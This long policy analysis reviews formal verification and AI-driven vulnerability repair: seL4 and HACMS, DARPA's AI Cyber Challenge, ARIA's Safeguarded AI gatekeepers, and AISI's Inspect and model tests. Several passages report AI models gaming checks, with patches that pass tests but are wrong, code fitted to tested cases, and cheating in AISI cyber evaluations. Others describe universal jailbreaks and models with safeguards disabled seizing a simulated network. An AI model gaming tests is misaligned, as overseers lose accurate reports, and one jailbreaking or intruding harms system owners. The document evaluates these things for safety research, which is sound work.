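| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Source code and documents, for six weeks | Did not get in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the camera's partition | Destroyed the camera software but could not leave the partition |
| Helicopter after phase 3 | An infected USB device, and a camera with malicious software already installed | Could not disable the camera or change the route |

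In the first test, the red team made the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the helicopter in less than an hour. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

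For phase 1, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code in a language that rules out memory errors, which attackers often exploit. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.

The phase 2 test is the most informative because it gave the attackers access from the start. The red team had administrator rights in the partition that ran the camera software on an ordinary, unverified Linux system. They attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying, and the flight controls kept working. DARPA repeated the test on the helicopter with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

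Six weeks without a successful attack would be weak evidence by itself, since a better team with more time might have succeeded. It is more convincing here because it matches what the proofs predict. DARPA held a later test in August 2021, when it took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited outsiders to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), who leads the seL4 research group and so is not a neutral source, reported that they failed.

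### What the proofs left out

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. They don't cover jamming, because nobody can guarantee that a radio message will arrive. They also don't protect against someone who steals the operator's credentials, because Cofer and colleagues decided that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft.

Some of the software also remained unverified. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system, VxWorks, and depended on the seL4 computer in front of it for protection. The researchers had not verified most of the tool that assembled the finished software. The red team drew accordingly limited conclusions in its final report. It called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and found no exploitable flaws in the parts the researchers had rebuilt.

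Assumptions can also be wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a proof of correctness. Researchers who tested various compilers on random programs found bugs in CompCert only in parts that its proof assumed to be correct. Every other compiler they tested also had bugs in the part that CompCert's proof covered.

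The main drawback of formal verification is the labour it takes. The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving their proof tools. The proof is 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code. Leaving out the work on tools, the team verified about 900 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines, would take about 5,400 person-years. A 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

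Speed is a smaller problem. seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for a comparable kernel without a proof.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should verify only the small pieces that everything else depends on, and should write the code and the proof together. They expect complete proofs to remain too expensive for many industries unless regulators, insurers or the courts make faulty software costly.

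### Later use of seL4

seL4 has been open source and free to use since 2014. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) presented work on running existing software with its source code unchanged on seL4, which would avoid much of the cost of a rewrite. In 2021 the University of New South Wales agreed with the Swiss company Neutrality to develop protected communications for humanitarian organisations, according to Trustworthy Systems, Heiser's research group.

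These examples show more than a decade of interest, and the British agency ARIA has used HACMS as a precedent for its Safeguarded AI programme. But the examples are mostly demonstrations and research agreements, and they don't show how many vehicles or devices rely on seL4 every day. HACMS's managers had hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. This had evidently not happened on a large scale by 2025, when DARPA was still offering defence companies money to try formal methods.

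### How an automated system finds and repairs a flaw

The advice to verify only new code doesn't help with the millions of lines already in use. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, run with the US health research agency ARPA-H, targeted that code. In an earlier DARPA contest, from 2014 to 2016, automated systems attacked and defended simplified programs on an artificial computer design. The new contest used real open-source software and required the finalists to publish their systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

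Suppose a program that reads documents reserves 64 bytes for the author's name and never checks how long the name is. A longer name would overwrite other data, which an attacker might exploit. A typical system in the contest would deal with this flaw in six steps.

1. It builds the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it writes outside the memory it has reserved.

2. It looks for inputs that trigger these checks. A tool called a fuzzer tries huge numbers of slightly altered documents. A language model also reads the source code and writes inputs that random changes would rarely produce, such as a valid document with a 200-letter name.

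3. It keeps any input that crashes the program as proof that the flaw exists.

4. A language model looks for the cause and writes a patch, in this case a check on the length of the name.

5. The system rebuilds the program, confirms that the same input no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests. If something fails, it goes back to step 4.

6. It removes duplicates and submits the crashing input together with the patch.

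The language models helped the finalists find more flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the final by some of its participants and organisers, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow complicated rules. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

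### Scoring

An input that proved a flaw earned up to 2 points, and a patch up to 6. A correct judgement on a warning from another analysis tool earned up to 1 point. Teams could gain up to 7 points for correctly linking their findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for linking findings wrongly. Answers lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

The organisers then reduced each team's score on a challenge according to r, the share of its submissions there that were correct. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit this formula:

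multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

Giving patches three times the weight of crashing inputs was sensible, because a volunteer who maintains free software gains little from a list of problems without fixes. By the same reasoning, the accuracy rule looks too lenient, since a maintainer would probably stop reading the patches if half of them were wrong. Even so, the rule decided second place. Theori lost 16.3 points to it, finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less in prize money as a result.

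### Results of the final

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, most of them modelled on past flaws.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those identified. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

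The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the teams had patched 12. These flaws are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, but the teams repaired a much smaller share of them.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task, where a task is a proof, a patch, an assessment or a linked report. This is hard to reconcile with the $359,000 that DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives for total spending on computing and language models. At $152 each, that total would mean about 2,360 successes, but the seven teams would have had only about 1,400 even if they had all found, patched and reported every planted flaw and judged every warning correctly. DARPA may have counted duplicates.

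Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 each. This overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because the seven teams repeated one another's work, but it leaves out two years of development. The prizes alone came to $22.5 million: $2 million for each of the seven finalists after the semifinal (DARPA, 2024), then $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three.

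The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits and Theori stalled partway through, probably because Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Even the winner's system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues think that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

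### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Automated tests can show that a patch stops a crash, but not that the patch is right. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, in a version from August 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human experts rejected 20 of them, or 38%. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause. Another, for an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

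The two highest-placed teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Theori's figure was 68%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program again or had a language model criticise the result. An error rate of one in six is still too high for a hospital to install patches without a person checking them. A seL4-style proof would catch such mistakes only if somebody had first specified exactly what the program should do, and most open-source projects have no such specification.

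### What happened to the tools in 2026

All seven teams released their code, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its system as a single block, so nobody could combine one team's search tool with another's patching tool. The verdict is slightly harsh, since three teams had released simpler versions that run on one machine and a fourth had published instructions for a single-machine setup.

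Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS to solve these problems. It runs the systems on a user's own computer, lets them exchange findings, and cuts off any system that reaches its spending limit, since one system can use more than $1,000 of language-model credit an hour. The team moved Atlantis to the new framework and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. Georgia Tech (2026) announced in April that the team was working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to bring OSS-CRS into wider use. This gives OSS-CRS a better chance of long-term maintenance than seven separate archives would have.

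DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million to reward finalists for fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this scheme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. They received an average of $10,000 per flaw. These findings are the clearest evidence that the contest benefited people outside it.

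Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori sells a commercial version of its system but had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted the service but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with a government project on medical devices, though it had to build a new system because the devices' software usually comes without source code. The slow uptake, even though the tool was free, supports the objection that a good safety tool may find few users.

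### Competition from frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of them remained unpatched. SANS Institute's *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats these figures, which come from Anthropic itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws.

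The DARPA finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their systems are about as effective as commercial models and much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get poor results. The finalists have an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with equal budgets on the same code. The finalists' systems also use commercial models, so the two are not really alternatives. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so a better commercial model should improve the finalists' systems too.

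Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that Trail of Bits has since committed its whole security research organisation to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative that uses OpenAI's models and coding tools to help open-source projects. Less than a year after finishing second in a public contest, the firm evidently found it worthwhile to work with a frontier company's tools.

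Repair is now the bottleneck. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that on 25 October Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 projects. Its engineers had written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 466, or 23% of all findings. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21 new faults, none of which weakened security. Plausible but faulty patches therefore remain a problem even when they go through human engineers.

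Unconfirmed findings also take up maintainers' time. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used data-transfer project, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

Frontier models have therefore probably reduced the value of the public systems' search tools more than the value of their methods for confirming flaws and testing patches. The contest's data is also useful. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of coding tools and newer models on 63 crashes from the final. It is harder to judge what would have happened without the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported it but had commercial reasons to improve their models' coding, so they would very likely have built models that find flaws anyway. A free, published system that also proves flaws are real and repairs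 them is more plausibly a result of the public money.

### Explainable AI and protection against deception

HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge dealt with ordinary software, but DARPA has also tried to make neural networks more dependable. Its Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded ways to show users why a model had reached a conclusion, for example by marking the parts of a photograph that most influenced the result. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019, looked for defences against inputs altered to fool a model, such as a road sign with a few stickers that make a car misread it.

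Both programmes produced software that others can use. XAI's includes a toolkit of explanation methods, and GARD's includes Armory, a platform for testing defences. Neither programme produced a guarantee like seL4's. A proof needs a precise specification, and nobody can write one for "recognise every pedestrian" as the seL4 team did for a kernel. An explanation can also be convincing without accurately describing what the network did.

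DARPA's later plans are the best available evidence of how much these programmes left unsolved. AI Forge's first research challenges in 2026 again covered interpretability and robustness under attack. Daigle reports that when DARPA launched CLARA the same year, its officials said systems built around machine learning typically have weak assurance and lack real safeguards.

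## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body modelled on DARPA, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024. A large neural network could not be formally verified as the seL4 microkernel had been, so ARIA planned to leave the powerful AI unverified and require proof only of the AI's outputs.

ARIA's 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a secure facility where frontier models would design narrower systems, mainly for critical infrastructure. Each design would come with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe in its intended setting. Nora Ammann recalls in the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such "gatekeepers".

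### How a gatekeeper would work

The design is an example of guaranteed-safe AI, an approach that ARIA's first programme director, David Dalrymple, set out with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has four parts. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to write the control software for a vaccine fridge.

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the fridge. Let x be the number of degrees between the actual temperature and the target, and u the correction that the controller makes. A very simple model is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

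2. They write a specification, which states what behaviour is acceptable. Here, the temperature must settle at the target from any starting point. In a riskier application, the specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

3. The AI proposes a controller, for example u = −0.5x, together with evidence that it meets the specification.

4. A small program checks the evidence. If the check fails, the gatekeeper rejects the controller.

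The hospital has to trust the model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI, because the checker rejects a mistaken or deceptive proof.

### Why checking is easier than searching

With that controller, the model becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so each step halves the error. A fridge that starts 8 degrees too warm is 4 degrees too warm after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three. But a test like this covers only one starting temperature.

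A certificate covers all of them. Take the function V = x², which is never negative. After one step its value is (0.5x)², or 0.25x². V loses three-quarters of its value at every step, so it shrinks towards zero, and the error shrinks with it. V is a Lyapunov function, and it proves without simulation that the system settles.

Finding V was easy here, but a second variable already makes it harder. Consider this system:

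x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

The obvious guess, V = x² + y², fails. If x is 0 and y is 1, V rises from 1 to 4.25 in one step. V = x² + 8y² works, though finding the 8 takes some trial or calculation. To check it, the gatekeeper only needs to work out how far V falls in one step:

fall = 0.25x² + 0.5(x − 2y)²

Squares are never negative, and both terms are zero only when x and y are zero, so V always falls until the system has settled.

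Controllers for a power grid have far more variables and may contain neural networks, so writing a certificate by hand is impractical. Ammann wants AI to search for one, often by training another neural network to serve as V. Checking the certificate can take a lot of computing, because the checker must confirm that V falls in every state the system might reach. But the checker can stay small enough for people to inspect, however complicated the search becomes.

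### Whether the model can match the world

The main technical objection is that the proof covers the model, and the real fridge may behave differently. Suppose its cooling unit is five times as strong as the engineers assumed. A correction meant to be half the error would then be two and a half times the error. An error of 1 degree would become −1.5, then 2.25, and the temperature would swing more and more widely. The certificate would still pass, because the checker tests it only against the model.

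In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proofs work for computer programs. But he argues that most of the AI threats that worry people involve physical systems too complex to model, such as the human body, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough for a proof.

Specifications can be wrong too. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write a specification may gain a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

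Supporters reply that a model need not be exact if it allows for what the engineers don't know. If they know only that the cooling unit is between half and twice as strong as expected, they can put that range in the model. V = x² still works, because in the worst case the controller leaves three-quarters of the error and V falls by about 0.44x². ARIA has asked its theory teams for ways to build such models. Ammann also wants the models to cover uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. While the system runs, a monitor would compare new measurements with the model, and a backup controller could take over if they disagreed.

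This reply is good for a fridge, because its engineers know its physical limits. It is weaker when nobody knows how wide the range should be. An AI that designs proteins would need a model of everything those proteins might do in a patient, and Dickson's objection seems right in that case. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter published by SoTA Letters, Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for real systems is hard. Guaranteed-safe AI is therefore more promising for engineered systems than for the open-ended uses of AI that cause the most concern.

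### The change of course

ARIA originally reserved £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for machine learning. The money would have gone to one new non-profit, based in Britain, to adapt frontier AI techniques to the gatekeeper workflow. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, though they could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants also needed world-class security, a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity, and £3.6 million from other sources. Applications could include up to 40 pages on these organisational matters but only 10 on the technical plan. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

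ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He told colleagues that he would probably not select any team, because he now expected many of the abilities he wanted to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

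ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications work, which would have developed full products in two to four fields. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, the products were meant to show a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA had hypothesised that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says it dropped the phase because rapid progress had proved this false. A gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use it if anyone can also use a dangerous model through a chat interface.

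In the revised thesis, Ammann accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In Sandberg's terms, ARIA moved from a safety technology, which changes how people use the dangerous system, to a defensive technology, which protects the system's possible targets.

Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS, took over as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). Her background may have made the turn to verified software easier, although ARIA's stated reasons for the change all concern the pace of AI.

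The table compares the June 2025 plan with what followed.

| Plan in June 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: machine-learning organisation starts work | Cancelled, with the £18 million moved to tools |
| July 2026: choose two to four fields for full products | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity projects |
| September 2026: theory teams deliver a full definition of the modelling and proof languages | At least 7 of the 22 theory projects had closed by then |
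| August–September 2027: software complete, with the machine-learning organisation taking over its upkeep | Future upkeep undecided |
| End of 2027: products or real pilots | Verified cybersecurity components due by the end of November 2027 |

### Theory, tools and first applications

The 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, are supposed to contribute to a single dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. Ammann compares its most ambitious version with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several projects as closed, including one led by Ohad Kammar of Edinburgh on the programme's core representation. A project may be marked closed because its grant has ended, whether or not the team met its goal.

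The work has led to some published mathematics. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead an ARIA project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. Methods like theirs could let an engineer prove each machine in a factory safe under stated assumptions about its neighbours, then combine the proofs. Without such a method, a single proof would have to cover every part of a large system at once.

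Other teams are building the software. It will include a store where AI agents save models and proofs. The store will accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and many agents will be able to work at once, each on its own copy. A separate interface is meant to help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in a specification. That interface may matter more than the store, since people still have to decide what to prove even when AI can search for the proofs.

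Before the cancellation, the machine-learning organisation was supposed to maintain the finished code. Ammann now lists maintenance among the programme's open questions. The AI Cyber Challenge showed how much maintenance matters, because outsiders could barely use most of its systems months after the teams released them.

The first-phase application projects have brought ARIA into contact with possible users. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), there were nine teams, two led from Oxford. ARIA let all of them finish and considered extending a few. ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of common processes and is developing tools with industrial partners.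 The interviews are useful for choosing a problem, but they don't show that a drug company relies on the project's results.

### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call published in May, offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software components with machine-checked proofs of their security. By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight grants of £2.5 million would use the whole £20 million, so either some grants are smaller or ARIA has added money.

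The call divides the work into eight-week sprints. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, a separate red team attacks it for one week, and both teams' results help set the next target in the last week. The red team can watch the whole development process, which makes the test harder to pass. The red team is the programme's main provision for outside evaluation. It is independent of the blue teams, but ARIA pays it, and its reports go to the blue teams and ARIA. Publishing the reports would let hospitals and network operators judge the components for themselves.

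The schedule depends on AI making proofs much faster to produce. At the seL4 team's rate of about 900 lines per person-year, three people would verify about 300 lines in the six weeks. To finish a 10,000-line component, they would have to work more than 30 times as fast.

ARIA's best evidence that this is possible is a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. However, the models were given the specifications, and separate tasks are easier than one large program whose parts depend on each other. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint. Eight sprints at that maximum would cost £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant.

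Even a perfect proof would leave many attacks possible. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and attacks that exploit physical signals such as power use. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would remain even if every program had a proof, though the proofs could still be very valuable. The programme's shift to cybersecurity weakens Dickson's objection, because engineers can describe a processor much more precisely than a human body. But the manuals that define processors run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and some are ambiguous.

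A second, rolling call for blue teams opened in September 2026. ARIA planned to tell the first batch of applicants its decision on 30 November and said it might fund none of them. Applications that missed the October cut-off go into the next quarterly review. The original projects were due to start on 1 September, so the first red-team reports would have been ready in October and would cover only one sprint's work.

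### Companies are verifying code too

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first wrote formal descriptions of the processor and of Signal's cryptography, then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program matched them. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. Because DeepMind checked the machine instructions and not just the source code, a faulty compiler could not have undermined the result.

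The project took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. The proof failed on older versions of Signal because of flaws that Signal's developers had since fixed, which is a useful check on the method. The work covered only the encryption, not the whole app, and DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software. Even so, the project is close to what ARIA hopes its blue teams will do. DeepMind has released the specification and the proof.

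Private investors are also paying for such work. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic, which raised $120 million in November 2025, can now verify programs written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. Inc. Russia puts Harmonic's total funding at $295 million, several times the budget of the Safeguarded AI programme, and reports that another start-up, &Truth, has raised $70 million. It also reports a warning from Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, that his firm spent millions on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code through its own tests. Wilson sells testing, but his experience supports ARIA's decision to have a red team attack software that already has a proof.

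ARIA welcomes some overlap with companies. Dalrymple wants frontier developers to train their models on the programme's tools and examples. A model can sometimes cheat an ordinary test by writing code that handles only the cases tested, but this doesn't work when the code must be proved correct. Such training could make AI-written software more reliable, but it would also use British taxpayers' money to make the leading models more capable.

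Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, make a related complaint that ARIA's other grants have funded American companies and investors. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain. But where free software is developed doesn't determine who benefits from it. An American company could gain more from ARIA's tools than a British water utility that has nobody trained to use them.

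### Good management or a warning?

On a favourable reading of the cancellation, ARIA noticed its plan was out of date and stopped before spending £18 million on it. Public bodies often find this difficult. Japan's ICOT, for example, kept building special hardware for years after ordinary processors had begun to catch up. ARIA also published its reasons, including the embarrassing detail that Dalrymple had not realised he could stop. The direct cost was fairly small. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals, and other applicants had worked without pay.

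On the less favourable reading, the episode is evidence that public agencies shouldn't try to build AI capabilities at all. ARIA opened the £18 million competition in June 2025 for work that would start in 2026, and within months its own director thought the work had lost most of its value. DeepMind's proof a year later suggests he was right about where the technology was heading. A two-year public project to develop the same skills would probably have trailed the companies for most of that time.

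ARIA probably made the right decision, and the cancellation counts against public projects that develop abilities companies want for their own products, such as better reasoning about code. The evidence is limited because ARIA stopped before any organisation had tried, and its demanding conditions might have put off strong applicants. The case also provides little evidence about abilities with no obvious market.

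The cancelled organisation was also supposed to keep powerful AI in a secure facility under a board with a duty to the public. Companies supplied the technical skills sooner than Dalrymple had expected, but without those arrangements. ARIA gave up on this part because it no longer expected others to adopt gatekeepers in time, a judgement more about politics than about who builds better models.

The argument that ended the machine-learning award now applies to the rest of the programme. If DeepMind and Harmonic can verify important software themselves, ARIA's grants add most where nobody else will pay for a proof, such as old control equipment in water treatment or free software that volunteers maintain. A blue team that verified another popular messaging app would add much less. It is also unclear how much ARIA's shared tools add, since DeepMind produced the Signal proof in Lean, an existing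 language with an established community of users.

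## The UK AI Security Institute's testing tools and research grants

Frontier companies can now do much of the technical work that ARIA planned to fund, but an independent test of their models has to come from an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It isn't a regulator and can't block a model. It supplies free testing software, the results of its own tests, and research grants.

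AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the budget of its American counterpart at $10 million. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, nearly twice its current annual funding.

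### One evaluation in Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing models, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and each run produces a log. AISI's *Inspect AI*, an early version of the documentation, includes an example that tests whether a model can keep track of what people know.

1. The dataset is a list of questions with target answers. In one of them, a sweater is in a bucket on a patio. Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The target is "pantry", because she moved it herself.

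2. The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. A more elaborate one tells the model to reason step by step, then asks it to criticise and improve its answer. To test an agent, the solver can give the model tools and let it take many actions.

3. The scorer grades the answer. An exact comparison would reject "She'll check the pantry", so a second model reads the reply and judges whether it agrees with the target.

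4. The log records the questions, replies and grades, and the researcher can read them in a viewer.

To run the same test on another model, the researcher only has to change the model's name in the command, but small differences in score may be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. The scorer also makes errors. If it marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a model that is right 80% of the time will score about 77%.

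The log matters most in tests of agents, because a score doesn't show how the agent got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so two laboratories that set different limits can reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Who depends on Inspect

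By June 2026, more than 240 people inside and outside AISI had contributed to Inspect's code, and AISI had a companion collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations. To show how widely Inspect is used, AISI cites organisations instead of downloads. This is better evidence, since automated systems may download the same package every time they run.

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, depends more heavily on Inspect. After a three-month trial, it dropped its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company mentions various problems during the trial but expects Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build itself. METR also gave up its own tool, and has since built a cloud platform on Inspect and contributes to its code. Both organisations would face a lot of work if AISI stopped maintaining Inspect.

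Several other national safety institutes also use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The evidence that companies use it is weaker. hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* summarises a talk in which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted it. Allaire has an interest in the tool's reputation, and adoption by a large company may mean only some use within it, whereas Apollo depends on Inspect.

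Apollo, like METR, could already test models without Inspect. The public money mainly saved both organisations from duplicating engineering work and lowered startup costs for newer ones, which fits the public-good argument well.

### Two results from AISI's own tests

DSIT (2026) reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI's testers also look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

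This is an obstacle for a casual attacker but a small one for a determined group. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the need for hours of expert work may become less of a deterrent.

The second result is from December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with separate corporate, management and research domains and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for these domains. They had to take administrative control of the research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these results for three OpenAI models:

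| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newest model took about 36% as long as its predecessor and cost about 39% as much. To get into the network, the models formed hypotheses about its defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

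The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security design, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. A hospital couldn't have run this experiment itself and would have had less reason to trust the result if OpenAI had been the only tester.

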